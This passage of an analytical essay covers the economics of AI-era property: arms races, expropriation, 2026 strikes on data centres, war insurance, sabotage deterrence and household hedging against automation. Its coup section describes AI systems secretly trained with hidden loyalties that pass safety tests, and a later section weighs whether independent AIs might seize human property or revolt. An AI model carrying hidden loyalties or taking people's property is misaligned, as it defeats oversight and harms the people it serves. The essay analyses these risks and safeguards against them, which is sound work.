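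The fraction *k/(1 + k)* does not depend on the price of weapons. If drones become ten times cheaper, both sides buy ten times as many, neither gains an advantage, and they spend as much as before. Most real countries spend only a few per cent of their income on their armed forces, presumably because alliances, nuclear weapons and the difficulty of running a conquered country leave much less of their wealth at stake than in the example.

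In his essay for Forethought, Trammell uses "contest goods" to mean things whose value to people depends on how much they have relative to their rivals. His examples include weapons, cybersecurity, legal services and marketing. In his central case, doubling the supply of a contest good halves its price, so total spending on it stays the same. Spending on lawyers might fall instead, because once both sides have enough of them, the outcome depends on the evidence and further spending doesn't change it.

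Military spending could instead rise. Small armies sometimes win through luck, but Trammell suggests that with very large forces, luck might matter so little that the bigger spender would almost certainly win. In the formula, *k* would rise as armies grew. If it rose from 1 to 5, the rivals in the example would increase their spending on weapons from half their resources to five-sixths, however cheap each weapon had become.

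Trammell showed that demand for human-made goods could raise labour's share of income if people had enough of everything machines make. An arms race of this kind would prevent that. Governments that feared each other would never have enough weapons, and if machines made the weapons, the income would go to the machines' owners. But Trammell describes this only as a possibility. AI might make wars less decisive, for example if cheap drones helped small countries defend themselves.

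### Rulers who protect what they can tax

Inside a country, one force is usually much stronger than the rest, and it often protects property instead of taking it. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). Suppose a village grows 100 sacks of grain a year. If a roving bandit takes all 100, the villagers stop growing more than they can hide. A bandit who settles down and takes 40 sacks a year has collected more by the third year. He also has a reason to keep other bandits out, because their thefts leave less for him. Olson thought many governments began this way. But he warned that a ruler who expects to lose power soon will behave like a roving bandit. In the example, a ruler with two years left gets 100 sacks by seizing everything and 80 by taxing.

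The settled bandit restrains himself only because villagers who lose everything stop working. Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, gives Soviet Russia as an extreme example of that response. Under a policy called War Communism, which began in 1918, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, took crops from peasants and suppressed private trade. Assadi says in an interview with Filan (2026), *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, that industrial output fell by 80 per cent, the grain harvest by 40 per cent and the population of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60 per cent. Russia was also in a civil war, so confiscation cannot explain the whole collapse, but Lenin abandoned the policy in 1921.

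Robots would keep harvesting for whoever had seized them. A ruler would still need somebody to decide which new factories to build, which has been a weakness of state ownership. But Trammell and Patel point out that a state could own all the capital without planning the economy centrally. AI entrepreneurs could compete, test new products and respond to prices, while the state collected the profits. If this worked, rulers would lose the main reason Olson gives for leaving property in private hands.

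Governments could seize AI companies long before full automation, and the temptation would depend partly on how long the assets last. Oil states that took over foreign companies' fields in the 1970s gained decades of income, but chips lose value much faster. In the earlier example of hardware that costs 100, a government that seized it after two years would collect rents of 39 over the next three years and could then sell what was left for about 10. The seizure would also deter the investors who would have paid for replacements. This gives a country that has to import its chips a strong reason to leave data centres alone, unless it wants them for military use, though a country with its own chip factories has less to lose.

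Seizure can also be partial. Truman's order left the steel companies' shareholders with their shares but took away control of the mills, and a government could do the same to a data centre in an emergency. The American constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. But owners who received today's market price for an AI company would miss any later rise in its profits, which under full automation could be most of the return they had hoped for.

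### Orders that soldiers can refuse

A ruler who wants to seize property, or the whole state, has so far needed many people to carry out orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Members of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance, and the coup collapsed within three days.

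Soldiers can stop a ruler only if enough of them refuse orders, or if the ruler fears that they will. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, and the army cleared Tiananmen Square anyway.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, even in established democracies. They describe three ways a small group or one person might take power. A head of state or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that answer only to him, leaving nobody to refuse his orders. Someone at an AI company could secretly train its systems to be loyal to them, and military robots built on those systems might pass every safety test and reveal their loyalty only after the army had deployed them. A few insiders with sole access to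 the most capable AI could use it for strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design until no one could resist them.

The recommended safeguards are meant to stop any one person from controlling all the machines. AI companies would train their systems to refuse to help with a coup, and outside auditors would search those systems for hidden loyalties. Several institutions would have access to the most capable AI, so that a legislature could check what the executive was doing with it. Armies would buy AI from several independent suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one supplier's systems could not compromise the whole force.

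Buying from several suppliers matters because copies of one system behave alike. If ten thousand robots run the same software, whoever can change that software decides for all of them, whereas the protesters of 1991 benefited from many people making separate decisions. A robot army that reliably refused illegal orders might still protect a constitution better than human soldiers do, because threats of dismissal or execution would not deter it.

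People disagree about how hard it would be to change the software in secret. The blogger Scott Alexander discusses this in a reply to *On Owning Galaxies*, a forum post that ridicules the idea that shares in AI companies would make people the owners of galaxies. He argues that a chief executive who wanted the company's AI to serve him personally would have to replace the staff who train it with loyal but equally skilled people. They would then have to alter every important model, probably over months, without anyone telling the government. He would also need a lead so large that no other company or country could stop him. Other commenters answer that Stalin rose by appointing loyalists, and that a whole company might cooperate if its leader gave it a respectable excuse. Alexander's obstacles all depend on people having to go along with the plan, so they would weaken if AI did most of the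 training and testing, though he thinks a plot that waited for this would need some implausible assumptions about who had access to what.

### Human property among more capable AI systems

So far, the machines have been weapons controlled by people. If AI systems became far more capable than people and pursued their own goals, they would respect property only if they chose to, because human courts and police could not force them.

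The economist Robin Hanson gave a reason why they might in *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on Overcoming Bias. He compares living among such machines to choosing a foreign country to retire in. A retiree has no skills to offer, and so looks for friends, low prices and neighbours who do not steal. The neighbours' values hardly matter. If robots settled disputes with people under the same law that kept the peace among themselves, he argues, people could live comfortably on the income from what they owned, though no longer at the centre of events. His comparison has an exception in democracies, where newcomers might vote to change the law that protects everyone else.

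One objection is that a stronger party obeys the law only while it gains by doing so. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a response to Hanson, starts from a simple condition under which the stronger party takes someone's property if its value to the taker, minus the cost of seizing it, exceeds the value of what the owner would produce with it. Suppose a group of AIs could seize land worth 100 to them at a cost of 10, and its human owner would produce 30 with it. The AIs would gain 90 by taking the land and at most 30 by leaving it alone. Full automation would make people's contribution even smaller, and better weapons would lower the cost of seizure.

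Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) think the law could change this calculation. They argue that under present law, people and AIs would probably be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Suppose peace is worth 3 to each side and war is worth 1, while a surprise attack gives the attacker 4 and the victim nothing. Each side then attacks. If AIs could own property and make contracts, trade might raise the value of peace to 5, and neither side would want to attack a peaceful partner.

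But Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to trade for human labour, for example to maintain data centres, and under full automation such labour would be worth little. Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers, therefore makes an argument that does not depend on people being useful. He points out that the other 49 American states could change the constitution and take Alaska's property, worth about 1 trillion dollars, and could easily win a war against Alaska. He thinks they don't mainly because everyone else would fear being next and would stop working and investing. AIs that owned property would have the same reason to leave people's property alone.

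Filan objects that the AIs could draw a clear line between those who produce something and those who produce nothing. Assadi replies that each generation of AIs would expect a better one to replace it, and would not want a rule that allowed others to rob the obsolete. This reply works only if AI keeps improving and older systems still own things they want to keep. If AIs could upgrade themselves indefinitely, they would not fear becoming obsolete. Assadi answers that people might then be able to upgrade themselves too, but Filan thinks it would be much easier to alter an AI than a brain.

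Assadi accepts that his argument would fail if a single AI overtook everyone else and so had nobody to fear, or if AIs cooperated so well that they no longer needed property rules. He guesses that there is a 5 to 10 per cent chance of explosive self-improvement in AI software. In his reading of history, total expropriation is most likely when a much stronger society suddenly meets a weaker one with which it shares no institutions, as when British settlers reached Tasmania. The British also conquered India, but some royal houses there kept their lands until 1948. He therefore thinks human property would be safer if AIs joined the economy gradually and worked alongside people for a long time.

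Assadi's argument is harder to defend for a society that reliably protects the property of insiders but not of others. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that many AIs might respect each other's property under rules that people had no part in. Zvi adds that groups with great wealth and little power have often lost their wealth while everyone else's property stayed safe. Assadi considers the removal of the Cherokee a mistake because it gave other tribes less reason to trust American promises. But settlers did not conclude that their own farms would be taken next, because the distinction between them and the Cherokee was clear. The distinction between people and machines might be at least as clear, so AIs might take people's property without fearing for their own.

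AIs would also have more reason to seize people's property if people owned a larger share of the total. Suppose all property is worth 1,000, and that seizing people's share would reduce the value of the AIs' own property by a tenth, because the AIs would trust each other less afterwards. If people own 900, the AIs gain 900 and lose 10, but if people own 50, the AIs gain 50 and lose 95. Hanson's retirees would be safer by this reasoning because they own only a small part of a vast economy. The human owners in Trammell and Patel's essay hold nearly everything, so the AIs would have a much stronger incentive to rob them. Trammell and Patel say they are only exploring what follows from Piketty's model, so their forecast depends on those owners keeping their property.

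People's share of capital could shrink without any theft. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, compares them to the landed aristocrats of the eighteenth century, who owned most of the capital and controlled the government when the Industrial Revolution began. In many countries nobody seized their land, but they lost their dominance because most of the growth was in factories and railways that other people had started. If independent AIs captured just 1 per cent of the capital in each round of growth, the human share would halve after 69 rounds. Beren thinks the share held by established owners usually falls much faster than that. They also find it hard to invest in everything new, since the most profitable firms may need little outside money. People might still become far richer than they are now, as many aristocrats' descendants did, while owning a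 shrinking share of the capital.

Beren wants to prevent this by keeping AIs under human instruction and never allowing them to multiply, trade and support themselves independently. Assadi's proposal would create the independent AI owners that Beren wants to rule out. Assadi replies, in effect, that AIs without rights would have nothing to lose by revolting, and that slave revolts have often ended in massacres. The choice between the two depends on whether developers can build very capable AIs that reliably follow instructions. If they can, there is no need to give AIs property to prevent a revolt, and the danger to owners comes from whoever gives the AIs orders.

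## Protecting data centres from physical attack

Courts and police can protect an owner only against people within their reach. In 2026, foreign armed forces attacked commercial data centres in the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia, and no court could stop them.

### The strikes of 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. Before sunrise on 1 March, Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Debris from another strike damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. But an Iranian news agency said Iran had hit the Bahrain site on purpose, Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE,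 Bahrain*. Banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region.

On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones (Haranas (2026), *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). A zone is a group of data centres that AWS keeps apart from the others so that one fault cannot disable every zone. According to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026), the damage in Bahrain covered several zones, more than AWS designs its services to withstand. Early reports had counted only one damaged site there, so either that count was too low or later attacks added to the damage. Most customers resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach.

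Russia began striking Ukrainian data centres in late September. By 8 October it had damaged or destroyed sites belonging to at least eight companies, according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026). Ukraine responded with drone attacks on three of the six data centres owned by Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. It hit Sasovo on 8 October, Kaluga on 9 October and Vladimir on 11 October. ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026) also lists strikes on a site belonging to the bank Sberbank on 14 October and on one serving the social network VKontakte on 18 October.

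Ukraine's strikes on Yandex data centres disrupted email, taxis and payments across Russia. One user complained of having no money for food because it was all in Yandex's payment service, Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) reports. Services that monitor diabetics' blood sugar also failed, and people in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan could not order taxis. Some Russian arbitration courts reportedly had to postpone hearings, so the strikes also interrupted the enforcement of other people's property claims.

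The lasting damage seems smaller than the first reports suggested, though most of the evidence comes from Yandex. ABC News reported on 22 October that the strikes had derailed Russian AI research. Four days later, Yandex said its three supercomputers were unharmed and it had moved them somewhere safer (The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026)). In November it said it had recovered 97.16 per cent of customers' cloud data. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimates the unrecovered data at roughly 100,000 terabytes. By December, Yandex had restored access to 99.99 per cent of the files on Disk, its file storage service, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026).

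Those percentages measure data. Equipment takes longer to replace, and experts expected Yandex to need about six months to do it. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Suspends 2026 Guidance After Data Centers Come Under Fire* (2026) reports that the company withdrew its financial forecast for the year in late October, though its shares fell only slightly.

### Large, fixed and slow to replace

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* attributes the vulnerability of data centres to their size, fixed locations and interdependent systems. The average data centre has covered about 100,000 square feet, and the largest AI campuses are far bigger. Unlike a bomber or a tanker, a data centre can't be moved when an enemy threatens it. It also depends on electricity, cooling and cables, so undamaged chips earn nothing if any of these fails. Some of the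 cables are far from the site and belong to someone else. Seventeen cables pass through the Red Sea and carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa.

Most existing security, such as fences, guards and cameras, is meant to stop intruders on the ground. *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) cites the analyst Jesse Marks, who argues that data centres are no more vulnerable to missiles than oil refineries or desalination plants. Gulf states have long defended those as national infrastructure, and he thinks the question is whether they will do the same for data centres. Even that may not be enough. Russia had strong reasons to protect its refineries, but Ukrainian drones still damaged so many that the country ran short of fuel.

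Rebuilding a data centre is slow because the owner needs construction crews, specialised power and cooling equipment, and months of testing. Jabbour's *When data centres become targets* cites an average American construction cost of 11.7 million dollars per megawatt. The first gigawatt of Stargate UAE, a project involving OpenAI and Oracle, costs 30 billion dollars, or 30 million per megawatt, presumably because that figure includes the chips. Some owners cannot buy replacement chips at ordinary prices. Yandex's supercomputers, for example, run on Nvidia chips that American export controls make hard for Russia to obtain.

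How much protection is worth buying depends on the expected loss from attacks. Suppose a site is worth 10 billion dollars and an attack would destroy 40 per cent of its value. If the chance of an attack is 1 per cent a year, the expected loss is 40 million dollars a year. If the chance is 5 per cent, the expected loss is 200 million. A measure that removed the whole risk for 100 million dollars a year would be worth buying at the higher risk but not at the lower one.

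The larger of these losses is 2 per cent of the site's value a year. An owner could easily absorb that while chips earn the exceptional rents of late 2026. If competition reduced the return on data centres to an ordinary 8 per cent, the same loss would equal a quarter of that return.

The calculation leaves out income lost during repairs and the losses of customers who cannot pay for food or check their blood sugar. Because owners do not bear most of their customers' losses, they tend to buy less protection than the public would want, which is an argument for minimum standards. Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024, and European Union rules impose security and resilience duties on their operators.

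### What each protection buys

No single measure protects the data, the equipment and the income together:

| Protection | What it guards against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Backups in other regions | Permanent loss of data | Storage and transfer fees |
| Dispersal | Losing everything in one attack | More sites to connect, staff and guard |
| Hardening | Intruders and nearby blasts | Stronger buildings, backup power and cooling |
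| Underground siting | Many attacks from the air | About twice the building cost, and delay |
| Air defence | Drones and missiles, while interceptors last | Weapons that other places also need |
| Spare parts | Long repairs | Money tied up in idle equipment |
| State guarantees | The owner's financial loss | Risk to taxpayers |

Backups are the cheapest protection, according to the computer scientist Murat Kantarcioglu, whom Jones interviewed. He recommends paying extra to keep copies in a different region from the original. Yandex customers who used its backup tools lost no data in the events of 2026, which supports his advice. But backups protect customers' data much better than the owner's income, because they need chips to run on. A company that kept a tenth of its chips idle for emergencies would give up about a tenth of its revenue while demand was high.

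Laws can also prevent companies from moving data out of danger in time. After the March strikes, an insurance platform in the UAE needed regulators' permission to shift its work abroad, because local rules require insurance data to stay in the country. Russia also requires companies to store data within its borders. Jabbour suggests that governments allow temporary transfers in an emergency. Ukraine limited the damage from Russian attacks by keeping critical data on servers in allied countries, but a government that sends its data abroad has to trust the country that holds it.

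Dispersal reduces the chance of the worst loss more than it reduces the average loss. Suppose a company replaces a 10-billion-dollar site with five sites worth 2 billion each, and every site, old or new, has a 5 per cent chance each year of losing 40 per cent of its value. The expected yearly loss is 200 million dollars in both cases. If the risks were independent, the chance of damage to all five sites in one year would be about one in three million. But an enemy that can reach one site can often reach the others. Yandex had rehearsed for the loss of one of its six data centres, but three were then hit within four days.

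The UAE is considering dispersal and other protections for a 5-gigawatt data centre campus it had planned on ten square miles of Abu Dhabi, with Stargate UAE as the first phase. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, says the project will now probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials are considering underground buildings, blast-resistant concrete and air defences, and might put the most sensitive data inside mountains. The first phase is likely to go ahead with some changes. The report's sources are anonymous and did not establish what the changes would cost or how close the new plan was to approval. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says work is proceeding as planned.

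Larry Hall, whose company sells bunkers, estimates that building underground in the United States costs more than 2,000 dollars per square foot, about twice as much as building on the surface. For an average data centre of 100,000 square feet, the extra cost would be about 100 million dollars, which is small compared with the price of a building full of AI chips. The delay matters more, because at late-2026 rents a long one could cost far more than the extra construction. Hall expects an underground site to take over three years, compared with one and a half to three years above ground. Bunkers are also harder to cool, maintain and extend, and they still need power and cables from outside.

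Air defence can protect a whole district, but only if the government has enough interceptors. Ukraine is short of American Patriot interceptors because the war with Iran has drained the stockpile, and Russia does not have enough defences to cover its territory. RUSI suggests that Iran was partly trying to use up the Gulf's air defences. If automated factories made interceptors cheap, they would also make drones cheap.

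Spare parts shorten repairs, but stored chips lose value as better ones appear. Power and cooling equipment becomes outdated more slowly, so an owner loses less by keeping it in reserve or by sharing a reserve with other owners.

Keeping military and civilian computing apart might offer some legal protection. International law protects a civilian data centre, RUSI explains, but an army may attack one with both civilian and military uses if the military benefit outweighs the harm to civilians. The American armed forces run some of their work on AWS, and outsiders cannot tell which data centres they use. Separation would make it harder to justify an attack on a site that serves only banks and taxis. But it would not deter a government that wanted to cause disruption, which RUSI considers one of Iran's likely motives.

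### War insurance and the state

Ordinary commercial insurance does not cover war, so owners have to buy a separate policy. *The cost of 'war insurance' in the Gulf has risen 1,900%* (Hoffman, 2026) reports estimates from Joe Peiser of the insurance broker Aon. Before the war, 100 million dollars of cover in the Middle East cost 250,000 dollars a year. By 2 April it cost 5 million, 20 times as much. The most cover that Aon could arrange for a single data centre had fallen from 3 billion dollars to about 100 million, a third of 1 per cent of the price of Stargate UAE's first phase.

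The new price is 5 per cent of the sum insured. A policy for 100 million dollars on a site worth billions could pay out in full after fairly minor damage, so the price does not mean that insurers expected to lose one site in twenty. The estimates come from one executive in the early weeks of the war.

A more serious problem is that one war can damage many sites at once. Suppose an insurer covers 100 sites like the one in the earlier example, each with a 1 per cent yearly chance of losing 4 billion dollars. Total losses average 4 billion dollars a year. If the attacks are independent, a reserve of 16 billion dollars is enough in more than 99 years out of 100. If instead there is a 1 per cent yearly chance of a war that damages every site, the average is the same, but the insurer needs 400 billion dollars to cover the war.

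If investors want to earn 5 per cent a year more than safe assets pay for putting that money at risk, insurance costs about 48 million dollars per site when the risks are independent and 240 million when they all depend on a single war. The expected loss per site is 40 million in both cases, so an owner might reasonably refuse to pay six times that amount for cover against a war. Few insurers could raise the 400 billion dollars required.

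Real risks lie between these extremes, but they are clearly not independent. *AI data center boom is concentrating risks brokers haven't fully mapped* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the insurance broker Howden found natural disasters, war and legal liability clustering in ways that separate insurance programmes do not capture. Insurers are also struggling with the size of the sites. *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that up to half the value of the largest campuses may be uninsured.

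A government can carry a risk like this because it can borrow after a disaster and repay the debt from decades of taxes. It can also partly control the risk through diplomacy and air defences. The World Economic Forum's *How war in the Middle East is turning governments into insurers* (2026) describes how a US government agency offered up to $40 billion of reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, when insurers withdrew cover from ships in the Persian Gulf. Analysts at JPMorgan estimated the missing cover at about $352 billion. The offer did not cover data centres. It also could not make the voyage safe, and in April Iran was still limiting access to the Strait of Hormuz.

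If state guarantees are too cheap, companies have less reason to avoid dangerous places, because taxpayers would cover the losses from an attack while shareholders kept the profits from peaceful years. A government can reduce this problem by charging a premium that reflects the danger of each location, or by insuring only owners who keep backups and meet a standard of protection. A small country may also struggle to pay claims, since a war that destroys its data centres will probably damage the rest of its tax base too.

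### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that the vulnerability of data centres could help deter rival states from racing to build AI far more capable than people. If one state seemed close to succeeding, its rivals would fear that it would either dominate them or lose control of the system. They could respond by sabotaging the project, starting with covert action and cyberattacks and going as far as physical strikes on data centres. Since each state would expect this, none would make an all-out attempt.

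Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think states already have much of the ability to sabotage each other's AI projects, and want governments to make the arrangement more stable, for example by agreeing on which actions would provoke which responses, building large data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and allowing some inspection of AI projects.

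Whether the threat is credible depends on what sabotage would achieve. Suppose a state puts the harm from a rival's success at 100 and the harm from retaliation at 20. If it thinks the rival's project has a 10 per cent chance of success, the expected harm from the project is 10, and the state will not attack. At 30 per cent the expected harm is 30, so an attack that ended the project would be worthwhile. But if the attack only halved the chance of success, it would reduce the expected harm by only 15, and the state would not attack.

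One objection is that a state may be unable to estimate such chances reliably. Satellite images can show a data centre under construction but not a better algorithm, so a government might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Inspections and spies would help, though rivals would still disagree about what the evidence meant.

The attack might also achieve too little. Yandex says its supercomputers survived the October strikes and that it recovered most of its data. A developer can copy a trained model to another country, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips it needs. Dispersing data centres and building them underground would make sabotage harder still, so the measures that protect owners would weaken this kind of deterrence. Supporters can answer that the largest projects need too many chips to hide or replace quickly. Sabotage might then cause years of delay, but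 only while the most advanced AI still needed such projects.

The most serious objection is the risk of escalation. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas this proposal threatens an attack on a project that has not yet harmed anyone. A nuclear-armed state might treat a strike on its territory as the start of a war. Fear of sabotage could also lead developers to hide their projects, as Iraq did with its nuclear programme after Israel bombed one of its reactors in 1981.

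The strikes of 2026 are weak evidence for either view, because they took place in wars that had already begun and had nothing to do with a race for advanced AI. They do show that governments are willing to attack data centres, and they offer no sign that mutual vulnerability produces restraint. Russia attacked Ukraine's data centres although its own were exposed, and Ukraine retaliated in kind.

### Who gains from insecurity

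An attack that destroys computing capacity makes the remaining capacity more valuable. The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) reports that after the Yandex strikes, Russian firms expected higher prices for servers and cloud services because of the shortage and the cost of new protection. Owners would gain at their customers' expense while their own sites stayed undamaged.

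Lasting gains would go to the owners of safe locations. Suppose a company can build a 30-billion-dollar, one-gigawatt site in either of two places, and an attack would destroy 40 per cent of its value. If the yearly chance of an attack is 5 per cent in one place and 1 per cent in the other, the expected losses are 600 million and 120 million dollars a year. The company would therefore pay up to 480 million dollars a year more to build in the safer place. This is about 5.5 cents for every kilowatt-hour the site uses, enough to cancel out much lower energy prices in the riskier place.

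As with fertile fields in Ricardo's theory of rent, owners of safe land can charge the full difference in value between their land and more exposed land only if safe land is scarce. Safe sites with a large power supply and permission to build may be scarce, though empty land far from any enemy is not.

A government that makes a place safe can claim much of this rent through taxes or conditions on investors, much as Olson's settled bandit takes a share of the harvest he protects. Countries that control other necessities already make similar demands. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States in return for American chips. A state that also supplied interceptors and war insurance could demand more. Data centre owners who relied on it would have little power to refuse, because they could not move their buildings.

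The rent lasts only as long as investors believe the data centres are protected. Until March, the Gulf states had marketed themselves as safe havens, and one former American official called the war an "economic earthquake" for them. They still have cheap energy and money to invest, and construction continues. But Iran's security chief warned in October that data centres would be targets again if the fighting resumed.

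## How households could protect their savings

Owners of data centres can buy at least some insurance against war, but workers have no comparable way to insure their future pay against automation. For most workers, that pay is worth far more than anything they own. At 5 per cent interest, thirty years of pay at $60,000 a year is worth about $920,000 today, which is about 18 times the savings of a worker with $50,000 invested.

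### Assets that gain when wages fall

Investments can make up part of the loss if they gain value when wages fall. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that automation will ruin a worker's pay, and that an extra dollar would then be worth three times as much to the worker as it is now. The worker can put $100 into either of two funds:

| Fund | Payout if automation comes | Payout otherwise | Average payout |
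|---|---|---|---|
| AI shares | $300 | $80 | $102 |
| Other shares | $110 | $110 | $110 |

The AI fund pays less on average, but if the worker values each dollar received after automation at $3, the AI fund is worth $162 and the other fund $132. People buy fire insurance for the same reason, although it costs more than it pays out on average. The argument is weaker for an engineer at an AI company, who could lose both job and savings if the AI boom ended.

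Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, argues that this demand for insurance may partly explain the high price of AI shares. Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, specified the model and had AI agents write most of the paper. Each year there is a small chance of a sudden leap in AI. In the main example, the leap raises total consumption by 50 per cent but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 25 per cent less. AI companies' dividends more than triple, while other companies' rise by only 20 per cent. Investors would then pay these prices for each dollar of yearly dividends:

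| Yearly chance of the leap | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | $10.40 | $9.80 |
| 0.5 per cent | $15.50 | $11.10 |
| 1 per cent | $26.50 | $13.30 |

The insurance is expensive because, in the bottom row, $50,000 of AI shares would pay about $1,900 a year until the leap, compared with $3,800 from other shares. The insurance is also worth less if the leap might kill everyone, since nobody would be left to spend the gains. A 20 per cent chance of that lowers the price of AI shares in the bottom row from $26.50 to $20.50.

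Real AI shares are also highly priced, but this may be just because investors expect large profits. Anthropic's public offering opened one company to ordinary savers, but the shares available today can only be a partial hedge, because much of the wealth from AI would go to founders, early investors and companies that do not exist yet.

### How much of a wage savings could replace

A household would need $600,000 earning 10 per cent a year to replace a $60,000 wage, so savings of $50,000 would have to grow twelvefold. At 10 per cent a year, with nothing added or spent, that would take 26 years. If AI shares tripled in value, the $50,000 would become $150,000 and bring in $15,000 a year, a quarter of the lost wage. With a 20 per cent return, the savings would still have to grow sixfold.

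Most households therefore cannot protect themselves by hedging, and the many Americans who own no shares have nothing to hedge with. Government transfers could help them far more than hedging. In a more extreme version of Chen's example, total consumption rises tenfold while the typical household's consumption halves. A 30 per cent tax on the winners would raise that household's consumption to 3.5 times its original level, even if 27 per cent of the money were wasted.

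Modest savings could still cover a household's expenses between losing a job and receiving such help. A household that spends $5,000 a month could live on $50,000 for ten months, or for twenty if it halved its spending. It would need this money when its wages stopped, which is a reason not to hold all of it in shares, because their price might have just crashed.

### Why share prices can fall as profits rise

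A share's price depends on future profits and on the interest rate that investors could earn elsewhere. If profits stay constant, the price is roughly the yearly profit per share divided by the interest rate. If a company's yearly profit per share doubled from $5 to $10 but interest rates rose from 5 to 20 per cent, its share price would fall from $100 to $50.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, explain why AI could raise interest rates that much. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them more. People who expect AI to kill them also have little reason to save. In the standard formula for the first effect,

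*interest rate = ρ + g/m*

where *g* is the growth rate, *ρ* is the return people want for waiting, and *m* measures how willing they are to postpone spending in exchange for interest. If profits grow at the same rate as the economy, a share costs its yearly profit divided by the interest rate minus *g*. With *ρ* at 3 per cent, faster growth has these effects on the price of a dollar of yearly profit:

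| *m* | Price at 2 per cent growth | Price at 5 per cent growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $20 | $12.50 |
| 1 | $33 | $33 |
| 2 | $50 | $200 |

Share prices fall if *m* is below 1, because interest rates then rise by more than growth does. (Chow and colleagues state this condition the wrong way round, but their example, which uses an estimate of 0.1, agrees with the formula.)

Economists disagree about the value of *m*. In the Mercatus Center podcast interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin suggests 1 as a rough benchmark and says the best microeconomic estimates are lower. In a forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish cite the economist John Cochrane, who also thinks faster growth would lower share prices. But some of the regressions in their 2023 paper imply a value between 1.2 and 1.6, in which case faster growth would raise share prices.

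A fall in share prices matters less to someone who lives on dividends. In the top row of the table, the share loses 37.5 per cent of its value at once, but its profits then grow faster and it regains its old price in about ten years. Trammell and Patel therefore consider dividends a better guide than prices to what shareholders would gain. A household that lost its wages and had to sell shares in the first few years would still sell them for less than their old price.

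### Whether interest rates would rise

At the end of March 2026, 30-year US government bonds yielded 2.75 per cent after inflation. Halperin noted that this was the highest rate in 20 to 25 years but well within the historical range, and concluded that investors did not expect explosive growth soon.

Competition for wealth could also push interest rates up. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that save because their wealth when AI arrives will determine how much AI labour they control. In the model, this competition raises one-year interest rates to 10–16 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent without it.

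In a later model, Maresca reaches the opposite result. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), safe interest rates fall to nearly zero even though growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent a year. The extra return on shares over safe assets rises from 6 per cent to over 20 per cent. This can happen if AI enriches owners of risky assets while people who rely on safe bonds expect to become poorer and so want to save more.

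Andrews and Farboodi (2026) found some evidence of falling rates in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, which examined American government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term interest rates fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected general AI to arrive sooner. Andrews and Farboodi cannot tell whether investors expected lower consumption, saw less chance of an extreme outcome, or thought AI would make government debt safer. The changes are far smaller than those in Maresca's models.

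The price of a long-term bond depends heavily on interest rates. Suppose a bond makes a single inflation-adjusted payment in 30 years. If the interest rate rose from 2.75 to 5.75 per cent, the bond's price would fall by 58 per cent. If the rate instead fell to 0.75 per cent, the price would rise by 80 per cent. An owner who could wait 30 years would receive the same payment in either case.

### How different assets would fare

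No common asset does well in every case:

| Asset | Rapid growth | AI investment bust | High interest rates | Seizure or heavy taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad share funds | Dividends rise, prices may not | Large fall | Fall unless profits keep up | Some protection if spread across countries |
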